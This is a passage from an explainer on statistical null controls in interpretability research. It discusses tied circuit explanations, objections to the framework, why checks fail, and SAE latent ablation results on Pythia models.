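| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs, so the task is not identifiable. Asking for the smallest circuit still leaves a tie, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Adding questions about interventions breaks the tie, because only the circuit with both nodes answers them all correctly. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of an arbitrary one.

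Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that a probe's accuracy comes from the embeddings, or that a score doesn't measure what a researcher took it to measure. But a trained network could score higher than 100 random ones and still have two circuits that explain it equally well, and the comparison wouldn't help a researcher choose between them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, since it would only measure more precisely how well each circuit fits.

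### Objections to the framework

One rival view is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper argues that many of the better methods, such as probes with limited capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers adopted one at a time. The disagreement is partly about labels, because if limiting a model's capacity counts as statistics, most improvements to a method will too.

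Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research should uncover. The paper doesn't deny this, but replies that the evidence has to single out that algorithm, which is what identifiability means. This is a good reply because it gives realists more reason to care about ties, where several algorithms fit the evidence equally well.

Another suggestion is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. This can rule out some explanations, but the example with $A$ and $B$ shows that those left can be equally simple. Some researchers would drop causal language and treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. That works for questions about what the network does on ordinary inputs, but not for a claim such as "this component carries out this step", which is about what would happen if someone changed the component.

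Pragmatists judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. The paper takes the same view but notes that a practical benchmark without a null can also produce false discoveries. For instance, an SAE that helps detect spam should have to beat random latents at detecting spam.

Under the framework, researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but they should disclose the choice. The paper also exempts studies of how well people understand explanations and exploratory work that generates hypotheses. The exemption for exploratory work limits how far the framework applies to much SAE research, which often begins with browsing latents, but it ends once a researcher claims that a latent is something the network learned.

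### What a failed check can count against

Sometimes a check fails because the target is too easy. Patil and colleagues' network for the heat equation had an error of 0.1%, but probes could read the concepts about as well from untrained networks. The true solution is a smooth bump, which almost any network can represent. The failure shows only that this equation can't be used to distinguish trained from untrained networks, not that the network learned nothing or that the probes don't work.

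If the target is suitable, **the metric** may be at fault. The evidence for this is strongest when an obviously empty explanation gets a perfect score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics, where researchers look for simplified descriptions of chaotic systems. A common test is whether the simplified description can predict its own future. A description that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, because it is always zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 systems. It failed every time on a second test, which checked whether the description preserved anything measurable about the system.

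Two SAE results fit this reading. Heap and colleagues found similar average scores for latents that responded to different things, and the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues came close to trained SAEs on some scores but not others. If the metric is at fault, a better measure of the same SAEs should separate trained networks from random ones. Tests based on chess positions and protein annotations have done so.

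A failure counts more heavily against the method when its output is the same for trained and random networks, or when the method itself supplies the structure, because a new metric would fix neither problem. Guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps of an X-ray from trained and random networks, and flexible alignment maps learned to solve a task that the random language model could not.

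The best argument for blaming SAEs is that they don't separate latents shaped by training from latents that merely reflect the embedding passing through. Researchers usually look at individual latents, not averages over two networks, and a latent for the word "record" looks the same in either case. Nothing in the SAE's training objective favours one kind over the other. This is a limitation, but researchers can sort the latents by other means, for example by testing whether a latent's effect on the output fits its description.

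**The claim** can also go too far even when the metric and the method are sound. For example, a probe may read sentiment from a BERT with random weights, and a researcher may then attribute that sentiment to the model.

The same reading applies if an SAE correctly describes the simple computation a random network performs, a possibility Heap and colleagues raise. The only mistake would then be to say that training produced a latent such as the one for "record". A random network would be a proper null for claims about learning but not for claims about computation, because it performs a computation too.

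Researchers could test this view by removing the "record" direction at one layer of a random transformer and checking whether the "record" latent several layers later stops activating. If it did, the SAE would have captured something true about how signals travel through that network. A sceptic could reply that carrying a signal forward is too trivial to count as a computation, since any residual stream does it. Both sides would still agree that the latent is not evidence of learning.

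### Why a pass is weak evidence

A method's output can depend on a network's weights and still describe them wrongly. For example, a method could add up all the weights and use the total to choose a colour for each pixel. Its maps would explain nothing, but they would change whenever someone randomized the weights, so the method would pass the weight-randomization test.

One of Patil and colleagues' networks failed almost completely to learn a wave moving at a speed of 30, with an error of 98%, yet its latents beat the null networks on all four concepts. One latent had a correlation of 0.96 with $x - 30t$, the coordinate that moves with the wave, but it was tracking time rather than the wave. Because $x$ runs only from −1 to 1 while $30t$ runs from 0 to 30, $x - 30t$ has a correlation of about −0.998 with time alone on this grid. Once the researchers removed the effect of time, the latent's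 correlation with $x - 30t$ fell to −0.04.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how often a latent that passes a null also has the effect its label implies. The researchers trained SAEs on two Pythia models, at two layers each. They labeled each latent with the next token whose frequency rose most relative to normal when the latent was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as normal. This test rejected all 16 null latents they tried, including random directions, scrambled latents and latents that were almost never active.

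They then took the 150 latents with the strongest associations at each layer and removed each latent's contribution from the residual stream. If the label is right, this should make predictions of the labeled token worse by more than it does predictions of other tokens. This happened for 45% of the 405 latents they could test, but for only 0.5% of comparison latents that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Passing the first test is therefore informative, but more than half of the latents that passed it did not have the expected effect.

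The removal test may have missed the effects of some of those latents. To measure its sensitivity, the researchers used positive controls, which were directions calculated to influence the prediction of a particular token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the latents, so low sensitivity alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. However, a latent with a weaker effect would be harder to detect than these controls. In the larger model, removing the control directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

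The researchers also tried the opposite intervention, activating a latent where it is normally inactive. 65% of the latents passed this test, and 70% passed at least one of the two. A latent that fails one causal test may still affect the network in a way that another test can detect.
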